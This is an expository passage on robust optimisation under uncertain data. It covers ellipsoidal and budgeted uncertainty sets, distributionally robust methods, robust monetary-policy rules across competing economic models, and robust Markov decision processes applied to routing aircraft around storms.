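Interval sets are pessimistic when a constraint has many uncertain coefficients, because independent errors rarely all do their worst at once. An ellipsoidal set leaves out these extreme combinations. Write each coefficient as aⱼ = āⱼ + δⱼzⱼ, and let the errors z range over a ball of radius ρ, so that Σ zⱼ² ≤ ρ². The errors add Σ δⱼxⱼzⱼ to the weighted sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when the zⱼ are proportional to the δⱼxⱼ, and the largest value is ρ times the length of the vector with entries δⱼxⱼ. The constraint therefore becomes

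Σ āⱼxⱼ + ρ√(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

The protection is now a norm instead of a sum of absolute values. The program is no longer linear, but standard solvers can still handle it efficiently.

If the coefficients have independent errors with standard deviations δⱼ, the norm √(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, so the planner keeps ρ standard deviations away from the limit. For normally distributed errors, the probability of a violation is at most e^(−ρ²/2), or about one in a million at ρ = 5.24. The same bound applies to independent errors that average zero and never exceed δⱼ in size.

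Suppose that n terms each have δⱼ|xⱼ| = 1. Interval protection then takes up n units of the limit, and ellipsoidal protection 5.24√n. For 1,000 terms, that is 1,000 units against 166. But with fewer than 28 terms, ellipsoidal protection takes up more. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski add that the statistical argument requires strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are rare.

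Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare the two sets on the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The engineer chooses how much to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds strongly to signals from nearly overhead and as little as possible to signals from lower down. In the nominal design, the wanted response is about 1 and the largest unwanted response is 0.018. No real amplifier matches its setting exactly, and a 0.1% error in a setting has the same effect as a 0.1% error in the coefficients it multiplies. When they drew 100 samples of random errors of up to 0.1%, the largest unwanted response of the nominal design lay between 97 and 536.

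The ellipsoidal design has an unwanted response of 0.065 without errors. This stays below 0.066 with errors of 0.1%, the level the design allows for, and below 0.072 with errors of 2%. The interval design is just as stable, but its response without errors is 0.110. Robustness worsens the result far more here than in the NETLIB plans, where the loss was less than 1%. The ellipsoidal design's response is more than three times the nominal figure of 0.018, although nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

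### A budget for errors

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim leave out the extreme combinations while keeping the program linear. The planner picks a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty. The constraint must hold whenever up to Γ of its coefficients take their most harmful values and the rest keep their nominal ones. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal constraint, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's. If Γ is not a whole number, one more coefficient may move part of the way to its most harmful value.

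For a given plan, the protection needed is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. A planner might seem to need a separate constraint for every possible group of Γ coefficients, but there is a shortcut. For any number z ≥ 0, each term is at most z plus its excess over z, so the Γ largest terms add up to at most

Γz + Σ max(δⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0).

When z equals the Γth largest term, the two sides are equal. The planner can therefore put this expression into the constraint and let the solver choose z along with the plan. Each max becomes one extra variable and a few linear constraints. Because the problem stays linear, the method also suits problems with yes-or-no decisions, where norm terms make the search harder.

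In the factory, Γ = 1 means that either coefficient may be wrong by 1%, but not both. The best plan buys 100 units of filtering. The factory then emits 101 − 100 = 1 kg if the product releases 1% more, or 100 − 99 = 1 kg if the filter removes 1% less. All four plans below make 100 tonnes, and the ellipsoidal one uses ρ = 1.

| Plan | Filtering bought | Profit under the nominal model | Price of robustness | Release if both coefficients are wrong by 1% |
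|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 99 | £901.00 | none | 2.99 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 100 | £900.00 | £1.00 | 2.00 kg |
| Ellipsoidal | 100.42 | £899.58 | £1.42 | 1.59 kg |
| Interval | 101.01 | £898.99 | £2.01 | 1.00 kg |

A plan protected for Γ errors often survives more than Γ, because some errors help and offset the others. Suppose that a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, whose errors are independent, stay within their intervals and are symmetric about zero. Bertsimas and Sim prove that

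probability of violation ≤ e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

With the factory's two coefficients and Γ = 1, the bound is 78%, which is too high to be useful. It becomes useful when n is large, because the sum of n independent errors typically grows only as √n. For 2,000 coefficients, a budget of 136 keeps the probability below 1%, and a sharper bound in the same paper reduces the required budget to about 105.

Their main example is a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses the most valuable collection of items that stays within a weight limit. There are 200 items and the limit is 4,000. Each item's true weight may differ from its nominal weight by up to 10%. The probabilities in the table come from the sharper bound.

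| Γ | Bound on the probability of exceeding the limit | Best value | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given | 5,592 | none |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Reducing the bound on the chance of exceeding the weight limit from 0.57% to zero more than triples the loss in the plan's value, so the extra protection is hardly worthwhile if the errors are independent. But a badly calibrated scale might read every item 10% too light. The plan for Γ = 36.8 keeps only about 100 units of weight in reserve, so its load would then exceed the limit by nearly 300. Only the plan for Γ = 200 protects against this. The bound doesn't account for such shared errors because its proof assumes that errors are independent.

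### Where the set comes from

All these methods rely on an uncertainty set that is itself an assumption. In the NETLIB study, the errors of 0.1% were a guess based on how many digits of each coefficient seemed reliable. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the planner is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie inside the set. They also assume that the planner must fix every quantity before learning the data. A factory with an emissions meter, however, could buy more filtering as needed and would need less protection in advance.

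The older alternative is to give the coefficients a probability distribution and require each constraint to hold with, say, 99% probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that such a distribution makes sense for a problem like PILOT4, whose true coefficients are fixed but unknown. A Bayesian would answer that a distribution can describe the planner's beliefs about fixed numbers. But then the planner needs a source for those beliefs, which is the difficulty Ben-Haim raised about the remedy for the optimizer's curse. Ben-Tal and colleagues also like being able to enlarge the set of possible coefficients at will, much as bridge engineers make bars 30–50% thicker to allow for errors in their models. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a planner can assign more probability to one danger only by assigning less to something else.

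If the planner has past observations of the coefficients, she can use them to choose the set's size. Hong, Huang and Lam (2021), in *Learning-Based Robust Optimization*, split the data in two. They use one part to choose the set's shape, such as an ellipsoid that follows the correlations, and the other to choose its size. Suppose the planner enlarges the shape until it just contains all 59 observations in the second part. The chance that the resulting set covers less than 95% of the distribution is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, regardless of the number of coefficients.

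But the set doesn't need to cover 95% of the distribution. The planner only needs the constraint to hold, and a plan can satisfy it for many coefficients outside the set. In the knapsack example, if every weight is at one end of its interval or the other, about 100 of the 200 are at the heavy end. That is far more than the budget of 36.8, yet the load stays within the limit more than 99% of the time.

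In distributionally robust optimisation, the planner specifies a collection of distributions, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the plan whose average result is best under the worst of them. A common choice of ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within some radius ε of the observed data, with each of the N observations given probability 1/N. The radius is measured in Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

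For a cost that is linear in the uncertain coefficients, Σ aⱼxⱼ, the worst average over the ball has a simple form if the coefficients can take any value. Moving every observation a distance ε in the direction of x raises the average cost by ε√(Σ xⱼ²), and no other use of the same work raises it further. So

worst average cost = average cost in the data + ε√(Σ xⱼ²).

This is the norm term from the ellipsoidal set again, but the planner can now relate the radius to the amount of data. It also helps explain why equal weights are hard to beat in finance. Suppose an investor maximises the average past return minus ε√(Σ xⱼ²), with weights that add up to one. As ε grows, past returns affect her choice less, and in the limit she minimises the norm by choosing equal weights. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N Investment Strategy Is Optimal Under High Model Ambiguity*, prove the result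 for a broad class of risk measures.

The planner must now justify the choice of radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. With N data points and d uncertain quantities, where d is more than two, this radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so halving it for ten quantities takes 1,024 times as much data. Gao (2023), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that under suitable conditions a radius proportional to 1/√N is enough to guarantee the plan's performance, even though the ball may then miss the true distribution. In practice, planners often try several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

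The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2025) relates these methods to regularisation, the practice in statistics of penalising large weights so that a model does not fit noise. The programs grow with the number of observations and can become very large. *Mean Robust Optimization* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them by grouping similar observations into clusters and building the set around the cluster averages. With one cluster this is ordinary robust optimisation, and with one cluster per observation it is the Wasserstein method. In the paper's examples, clustering cut solution times by orders of magnitude with little or no effect on the quality of the plans.

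Held-back data come from the same past as the rest, so the planner can use them to estimate how large a radius sampling noise requires, but not how much the world will change. If the factory changes its filter supplier next year, a ball fitted to the old filters protects it only if the new ones are similar, and the planner has to judge how different they might be.

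## Interest-rate rules tuned to one model of the economy

Households and firms may change their behaviour when a central bank changes its policy, whereas a filter removes the same amount of pollutant whatever production plan the factory adopts. British officials ran into this problem of changing behaviour in the early 1970s.

Economists at the Bank of England had estimated how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. If this relationship is stable, a central bank can steer total spending, and so inflation, by controlling the quantity of money. An earlier Bank paper, quoted in Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In May 1971 the Bank proposed replacing direct controls on the banks with market methods such as changes in interest rates. Goodhart's *Competition and Credit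 Control* describes this as a decisive break with the old system. A year after the proposal, the equations were "spectacularly wrong", according to Needham's *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011).

Other countries had similar trouble. In an encyclopedia entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each central bank tended to target whichever measure of money had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. The optimizer's curse could explain some of this, since the relationship that looks most stable of several probably owes some of its apparent stability to luck. But losing that luck would only make the chosen measure about as unreliable as the rest. If it did worse than the rest, the targeting itself probably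 played a part. Goodhart says he meant his law as a humorous aside based on limited observation.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation of why policies based on an economic model can fail, now known as the Lucas critique. The relationships in the model summarise what people chose to do under past policies. Those choices depended on what people expected, so a new policy that changes expectations can also change the relationships.

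Suppose output rises half a point above normal for each point of inflation above what people expected. A central bank has kept inflation near 2%, with some accidental variation, and everyone expects 2%. In its data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of extra output. The bank fits a line to these data, aims for 6% inflation and predicts output 2% above normal. Once people expect 6%, output returns to normal but inflation stays at 6%. If the bank then refits its line to the new data, it will see the same apparent gain from moving to 10%.

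This differs from having a fixed but wrong model. In Doyle's example, the true actuator gain was the same whichever controller the engineer installed. Let V(π, *m*) be the value of policy π in environment *m*. The engineer does not know *m*. The central bank's payoff is V(π, *m*(π)), because the environment depends on the policy. The bank's fitted line described the old environment correctly, so more data from the old period, or a test on held-back data, would only have confirmed it.

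The remedy is to also model how people respond to the policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* does this by simulating existing models on the assumption that people forecast rationally, so that their expectations change with the policy. In the example, the bank would need to model output as depending on *unexpected* inflation, a relationship that holds under both policies. This larger model doesn't change with the policy, but it can still be wrong for other reasons, and economists disagree about how people form expectations.

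### Three models of the American economy

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, tested how much this disagreement matters. They chose the best interest-rate policy for each of three models of the American economy, then ran each policy in the other two. In all three models, the central bank sets a short-term interest rate and tries to stabilise inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain.

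The first model is forward-looking. Inflation this quarter equals 0.99 times the inflation people expect next quarter, plus 0.096 times the output gap, plus a shock. The output gap equals the gap expected next quarter minus 1.59 times the amount by which the real interest rate (the interest rate less expected inflation) exceeds its equilibrium level. Past inflation and output don't appear in the model, so expectations of future interest rates largely determine how well a policy works.

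The second model, by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, is backward-looking, so expected future policy has no effect. Inflation depends on its own values over the past four quarters, with weights that add up to one, so it doesn't fade by itself. A rise of one point in the past year's average real interest rate lowers the output gap by only 0.10 points in the next quarter, and the full effect takes several years.

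The third model, by Jeffrey Fuhrer, is mixed. People forecast rationally, but consumers adjust their habits slowly and past inflation affects present inflation.

Levin and Williams measure a policy's loss as

variance of inflation + λ × variance of the output gap + φ × variance of the change in the interest rate.

The weights λ and φ measure how much the central bank cares about steady output and steady interest rates, relative to steady inflation. Since economists dispute the right values, Levin and Williams tried twelve combinations. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the American economy's loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s, so they regard a loss 25% or even 50% above the best possible as satisfactory, and one far more than 100% above it as unacceptable.

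### Running each rule in the other models

The easiest policies to compare are simple rules of the form

interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ + α) × the past year's inflation + β × output gap.

The coefficient ρ measures inertia, or how closely the bank keeps to last quarter's rate. Each optimised simple rule comes within about 10% of the best result any policy can achieve in the model it was optimised for. The table shows how much each rule's loss exceeds the best possible loss in each model, again with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5.

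| Rule chosen to minimise loss in | ρ | α | β | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| All three, on average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| All three, worst case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

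The rule tuned to the forward-looking model destabilises the backward-looking model for all twelve combinations of weights, and the rule tuned to the mixed model destabilises it for seven.

The cause is the rule's inertia. With ρ = 1.5, an interest rate one point above normal must be 1.5 points above normal in the next quarter and about five points above normal after a year, unless inflation or output has meanwhile fallen below target. In the forward-looking model, people foresee this escalation and cut their spending at once, so the bank rarely has to carry it out. In the backward-looking model, people do not anticipate the increases, so the bank keeps raising the rate. Most of the effect arrives long after the rate has gone too high, and the bank then overcorrects in the other direction, producing swings that grow without limit.

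More elaborate rules are no safer. Levin and Williams also computed the fully optimal policy for each model. The policy for the forward-looking model still destabilises the backward-looking model in every case. When the bank puts no weight on output (λ = 0), that policy also raises the loss in the mixed model to more than 30 times the lowest possible.

Protecting a rule against small errors in one model doesn't help either, and can do harm. Marc Giannoni looked for rules that are robust to errors in the forward-looking model's coefficients, using statistical estimates of how large those errors might be. His robust rules have even more inertia than the optimal one, and inertia is what makes rules fail in the backward-looking model. He allowed for errors in the coefficients but not in the form of the equations.

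### One rule for all three models

Levin and Williams then searched for the single rule with the lowest average loss across the three models, weighting them equally, as a Bayesian with a flat prior would. The resulting rule has moderate inertia (ρ = 0.6), and its loss in each model is at most 26% above the lowest possible for that model.

Such a compromise exists because the models differ in what Levin and Williams call fault tolerance, an engineering term. To measure it, they move one coefficient of the rule away from its best value and see how fast the loss rises. In the forward-looking model it rises slowly, so a central bank can give up most of the inertia with little increase in the loss. In the backward-looking model it rises sharply once ρ passes about 0.75. A good compromise is therefore close to what the least tolerant model requires.

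Adding three more coefficients to the rule barely improves the average when the bank cares about output. Fine-tuning the rule helps in a single model, but the fine-tuning that helps is different in each of the three models.

When λ = 0, even the best compromise has an average loss 57–75% above the best possible, because no single coefficient on the output gap suits all three models. In the backward-looking model, the bank can influence inflation only by moving output, so it must respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two, it can work through expectations, and a strong response to output only makes inflation less steady.

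The last row of the table shows the minimax rule, which applies maximin to losses by minimising the largest loss across the models. The mixed model has high losses under any policy, so the rule mostly aims to do well in that model, and it does much worse than the Bayesian rule in the backward-looking model. Although the minimax rule has the smaller maximum loss, its largest regret is 10.2 units of loss, against 3.0 for the Bayesian rule.

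The minimax rule and the rule tuned to the mixed model have the same coefficients to one decimal place, but in the backward-looking model the minimax rule's loss is 89% above the best possible and the other rule's is 581% above. Both rules are evidently so close to making that model unstable that a difference in coefficients too small to show after rounding changes the loss greatly.

Levin and Williams also tested the Bayesian rule in five models that they had not used to choose it. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, its losses were between 5% and 52% above the best possible. This is decent evidence that the rule isn't merely fitted to the original three models, although all five new models include some forward-looking behaviour, so none is as extreme as the backward-looking one.

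### Hansen and Sargent's fictitious opponent

Listing rival models works only if somebody has written them down. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead start from a single nominal model and protect the policy against unspecified models that are statistically close to it. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between the decision-maker and a fictitious opponent who distorts the model to do harm. The opponent is a device for finding a policy's weaknesses, and the method doesn't assume that a real one exists.

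Suppose that outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* under the nominal model and that a policy gives it utility *uᵢ*. The opponent replaces these probabilities with *qᵢ*. The relative entropy of the new probabilities measures how far they have moved:

R(*q*, *p*) = Σ *qᵢ* log(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. In the multiplier problem, the opponent pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy, so the decision-maker values the policy at

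min over *q* of [ Σ *qᵢuᵢ* + θR(*q*, *p*) ]

and picks the policy for which this value is highest. A low θ makes distortion cheap and expresses strong distrust of the nominal model.

The opponent's best choice is

*qᵢ*\* = *pᵢ*e^(−*uᵢ*/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ *pⱼ*e^(−*uⱼ*/θ).

This is called exponential tilting, because it multiplies each probability by a factor that falls exponentially as utility rises. To see why it is best, substitute the definition of *q*\* into R(*q*, *q*\*) and rearrange. For any *q*,

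Σ *qᵢuᵢ* + θR(*q*, *p*) = −θ log Z + θR(*q*, *q*\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *q*, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when *q* = *q*\*. The policy's value is therefore −θ log Z. This formula uses only the nominal probabilities, so there is no need to search over all possible distortions.

QuantEcon's online lecture notes *Risk and Model Uncertainty* use an example with two outcomes. A plan pays 2 or 1, and utility is the logarithm of the payment, so the utilities are 0.693 and 0. Let the nominal probabilities be one half each and let θ = 1.

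1. The tilting factors are e^(−0.693) = 0.5 for the good outcome and e⁰ = 1 for the bad one.
2. Multiplying by the nominal probabilities gives 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to Z = 0.75.
3. Dividing by Z gives distorted probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.
4. The plan's value is −log 0.75 = 0.288, compared with 0.347 under the nominal model.

Someone who distrusts the nominal model values this plan the same as a guaranteed payment of 1.33, while someone who trusts the model would want at least 1.41 to give it up. If both were offered a guaranteed 1.35, the distrustful person would take the money and the trusting person would keep the plan. The opponent cannot reduce the value of the guaranteed payment, because the payment is the same in both outcomes and changing their probabilities has no effect.

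A variant called the constraint problem sets a limit η on relative entropy instead of penalising it. This is ordinary robust optimisation in which the uncertainty set contains every distribution within the limit. The worst distribution is again an exponential tilt, and θ is now the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, which is the rate at which raising η would reduce the policy's value. In the example, η = 0.057 produces the same tilt as θ = 1.

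If utility is normally distributed, the formula −θ log Z equals the average utility minus its variance divided by 2θ. A person who distrusts the model therefore behaves just like one who trusts it but dislikes risk more, and an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices alone. In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, lowering θ as far as possible gives H-infinity control.

Relative entropy also limits what the opponent can do. It is infinite if *q* gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model, so the method offers no protection against such outcomes. Levin and Williams repeat a related warning from Sargent himself, that distorted shocks still pass through the economy as the nominal model describes.

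### How large a distortion to guard against

A decision-maker still has to choose θ. Strzalecki motivates the multiplier criterion with someone who cannot tell similar models apart statistically. This suggests choosing θ so that the opponent can use only distortions that the available data could easily have missed.

The detection-error probability measures how often a statistician would choose the wrong model. She knows that the data come from either the nominal or the distorted model, and picks the one under which the data are more likely. The probability is the average of her error rates when the nominal model is true and when the distorted model is true. It is 50% for identical models, when she can only guess, and falls towards zero as the models become more different or the data accumulate. Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010), in *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, show how to use it to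 set the strength of the decision-maker's fear of misspecification.

For the plan that pays 2 or 1, the calculation gives these figures.

| θ | Distorted chance of the good outcome | Certain payment of equal value | Detection error, 20 observations | Detection error, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 50% | 1.41 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 1.37 | 35% | 19% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.33 | 22% | 4% |
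| 0.5 | 20% | 1.26 | 7% | under 0.1% |

If the decision-maker wants protection against any distortion for which the statistician would pick the wrong model at least 10% of the time, θ should be about 0.6 with 20 observations and about 1.3 with 100. It rises because more data justify more trust in the nominal model. The 10% threshold is a convention, but it is easier to discuss than a value of θ.

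### Smaller moves or larger ones

Central bankers often say that uncertainty calls for caution. The classic argument is in Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Suppose a bank wants to change spending by *y* and moves its instrument by *x*, where each unit of *x* changes spending by an uncertain amount with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The average squared miss is

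(*y* − *x*)² + σ²*x*²,

which is smallest when *x* = *y*/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the bank should make only 80% of the move that it would make if it knew the effect for certain. This reduces the average squared miss from 0.25*y*² to 0.20*y*². Caution pays because a larger move adds more uncertainty. A shock that the bank doesn't influence adds the same variance whatever *x* is, so it gives no reason to hold back.

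Alan Blinder, speaking as a central banker in 1995, summed up the advice as an instruction to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) notes that he thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, reports that a large body of later work had found exceptions.

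Many robust-control studies recommend stronger responses, for two reasons. One is that they place the uncertainty elsewhere, such as in how persistent inflation is. Suppose that next quarter's inflation is *r* times this quarter's, minus the bank's move, plus a shock. The bank's move is *k* times current inflation, and the bank minimises the variance of inflation plus the variance of its moves. If *r* is known to be 1, the best *k* is 0.62. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the worst case is 1.2, where inflation would grow if the bank did nothing, and the minimax choice is 0.79. Even a Bayesian who thinks 0.8 and 1.2 equally likely chooses 0.68, because responding too weakly to persistent inflation does more harm than responding too strongly to inflation that would have faded. Hansen and Sargent's opponent can create the same danger by distorting only the shocks. If he makes the average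 shock equal to 0.2 times current inflation, an *r* of 1 behaves like an *r* of 1.2.

The other reason is the worst-case criterion. Suppose the bank in Brainard's problem knows only that the effect of each unit lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If it makes 80% of the full move and the effect is 0.5, it misses its target by 0.6*y*. If it makes the full move, it never misses by more than 0.5*y*, so the minimax choice is the full move, with no reduction for caution. The Bayesian accepts a larger miss when the effect is weak in exchange for a smaller one when it is strong.

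Caution under uncertainty is sound advice for a central bank that is mainly unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy and cares about average results, but a bank that fears persistent inflation has reason to change rates more aggressively.

### Sims's objection

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the economist Christopher Sims criticised the use of these methods in monetary policy. A minimax policy is often the one a Bayesian with some prior would choose, and that prior may make no sense. Sims accepts minimax as a quick way to generate a prior worth considering, but wants the policymaker to examine it and discard it if she finds it absurd.

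The minimax rule in Levin and Williams is an example of what Sims had in mind. It is nearly the rule a central bank would choose if it were sure the mixed model was correct, although the only reason for favouring that model is that losses in it are high. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, made the check Sims asks for, using four models from the European Central Bank. The minimax rule reduced average performance only moderately, but the prior needed to justify it strongly favoured a single model.

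Detection-error probabilities are the best reply to this objection. They exclude any distorted model that the data would clearly have rejected, so the worst case cannot be wildly at odds with experience. Defenders can also deny that anyone believes the worst case, since the method is meant for people who cannot settle on a single prior. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* develops this defence by separating doubt about which of several models to believe from the fear that all of them are wrong.

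Sims had a second complaint, which this reply does not address. He thought the robust-control studies treated small errors in coefficients with great care while making dogmatic assumptions about larger questions. His examples were whether steady inflation affects output in the long run, and whether an economy could slide into deflation once interest rates approach zero and the central bank can cut no further. Using several distinct models, as Levin and Williams do, partly addresses this. But their three models are all linear and have no floor on interest rates, so a rule that does well in all of them has still not been tested in the situation the Federal Reserve faced at the end of 2008, when it had cut its rate almost to zero.

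## Routing aircraft when the storm probabilities are uncertain

Storms don't respond to an airline's routing policy as households respond to a central bank's, so past weather is a fair guide to future weather whichever routes pilots fly. But planners still have to estimate storm probabilities from a limited record. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe that the best policy for a Markov decision process (MDP) can be very sensitive to errors in its estimated transition probabilities. They helped revive the robust MDP, an idea from 1973 in which the planner gives each transition probability a range and optimises for the worst case.

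### A storm with two states

In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong applied the idea to a single flight. Weather accounted for about 80% of US air traffic delay in June 2000 and June 2001. Planners chose routes three to four hours ahead, using a forecast with a false alarm rate of 0.75 and a storm detection probability of 0.28. The aviation authority wanted 0.20 and 0.80 respectively. Planners usually treated any zone with a predicted storm as closed, even though many of these zones turned out to be clear.

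Nilim and colleagues instead model each zone as a Markov chain with two states, storm and no storm, and the zone can change state every 15 minutes. In their example, a storm persists to the next period with probability 0.80, and a clear zone turns stormy with probability 0.25. With several zones, the weather state includes the condition of each one, so the number of states doubles with each added zone. The method can handle about ten zones.

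In a straight line, the flight covers 360 nautical miles and takes 45 minutes. After 160 miles it reaches a possible storm zone 8 miles thick that stretches 192 miles to either side. Pilots know the condition of any airspace they could reach within 15 minutes, so they learn whether the zone is open before they get there. A policy is a rule for where to fly now and what to do after each update. The algorithm computes the policy backwards from the destination, choosing among points on a grid.

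A simplified version with two choices for the first leg shows why the probabilities matter. The table gives the total distance in nautical miles, calculated from the positions of the zone and the airports.

| First 15 minutes | If the zone is then clear | If it is then stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 360 | 596 |
| Towards the end of the zone | 418 | 529 |

Flying straight ahead gives the shorter average distance if the chance of a storm when the aircraft reaches the zone is below 47%. That chance is 25% if the zone is clear at take-off and 80% if there is a storm, so the pilot should fly straight in the first case and head for the end of the zone in the second.

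### From weather records to an uncertainty set

The probabilities come from counting. In the example, a storm persisted in 80 of 100 periods, and a clear zone stayed clear in 75 of 100. If N*ᵢⱼ* is the number of recorded moves from state *i* to state *j*, the probabilities *pᵢⱼ* that fit the record best are the observed frequencies. The log-likelihood,

Σ N*ᵢⱼ* log *pᵢⱼ*,

measures how well any other probabilities fit. Nilim and colleagues put into the uncertainty set all those whose log-likelihood is above some limit. For 95% confidence, a standard large-sample approximation puts this limit 3.0 below the maximum. The chance that a storm persists can then be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.88, and the chance that a clear zone turns stormy anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36.

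Neither range includes 47%, so in the simplified version the robust policy is the same as the nominal one. With only 20 observations of each state and the same frequencies, the second range would reach 52%. In that worst case, flying straight averages 482 miles and heading for the end of the zone averages 476, so the robust policy heads for the end even when the zone is clear at take-off. If the estimate of 25% was right, this adds 27 miles, or more than three minutes, to the average flight, while the worst case improves by less than one minute. This is a poor exchange, but it follows from maximin, which ranks policies only by their worst case.

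### Delays on the nominal and robust routes

Nilim and colleagues ran the full algorithm with the 100-observation counts. Treating the zone as closed delays the flight by 51.5% of its direct flying time, or about 23 minutes. If the estimated probabilities are exactly right, the nominal policy has an expected delay of 8.02%, or less than four minutes. If they are uncertain, its delay is at least 25.1%, or about 11 minutes. Under the same uncertainty, the robust policy has "almost 10% less delay". The paper makes its other comparisons by subtracting one percentage from another, so this probably means a delay of around 15%, or seven minutes.

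The paper plots these delays against the size of the uncertainty set and doesn't test the routes on recorded storms. It seems to compare worst cases over the set. No policy can beat the robust one on that measure, so the result measures how much protection is available, not how much time real flights would save. The largest gain comes from keeping the option of flying through the zone, which has little to do with robustness. The nominal policy keeps that option, and even with uncertain probabilities its reported delay of 25.1% is about half that of the traditional practice.

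### The robust Bellman equation

The value V(s) of a state is the expected total of future rewards under the best policy, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Values satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. To solve it, a computer starts with a guess for every V(s) and puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones. Updating one state in this way is called a backup. Each round of backups reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge.

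The robust equation lets an imaginary opponent choose the distribution of the next state from an uncertainty set U(s, a):

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The aircraft version minimises distance, so the max and min are swapped. Suppose that one action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action leads to a state worth 87. There is no immediate reward or discounting. The probability of 0.9 may be wrong by up to 0.05.

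1. Under the nominal model, the risky action is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.
2. In its worst case it is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85.
3. The safe action is worth 87 in both models.
4. The ordinary backup therefore chooses the risky action and stores a value of 90, while the robust backup chooses the safe one and stores 87.

If the nominal model is right, the robust choice, which is the safe action, is worse than the risky action by 3. It is better only if the true probability is below 0.87, and then by at most 2. A planner minimising the largest regret would keep the risky action, because its regret is at most 2, while the safe action's can reach 8.

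The stored value is then used to calculate the values of earlier states, so small uncertainties in the probabilities accumulate. A plan that needs ten successful steps in a row succeeds 35% of the time if each step has a 0.9 probability of success, as in the nominal model, but only 20% of the time if that probability is 0.85.

In return, the planner gets a worst-case value she can rely on. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the uncertainty set contains the true probabilities with 95% probability, the policy earns at least its computed worst-case value with at least that probability. An ordinary optimised value has no such guarantee and tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

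### Finding the worst distribution

With two possible next states, the opponent simply picks the worse end of a range. With more than two, there is a formula. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reduce the opponent's problem for likelihood sets to a search for a single number. In terms of rewards, if outcome *j* has observed frequency f*ⱼ* and value V*ⱼ*, the worst distribution is

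p*ⱼ* = λf*ⱼ* / (V*ⱼ* − μ),

where μ is below the lowest value and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outcomes with low values have small denominators, so they gain probability. Bringing μ closer to the lowest value strengthens the effect, and the computer adjusts it until the log-likelihood reaches its limit. For the risky action above, μ = −170 turns the frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.85 and 0.15.

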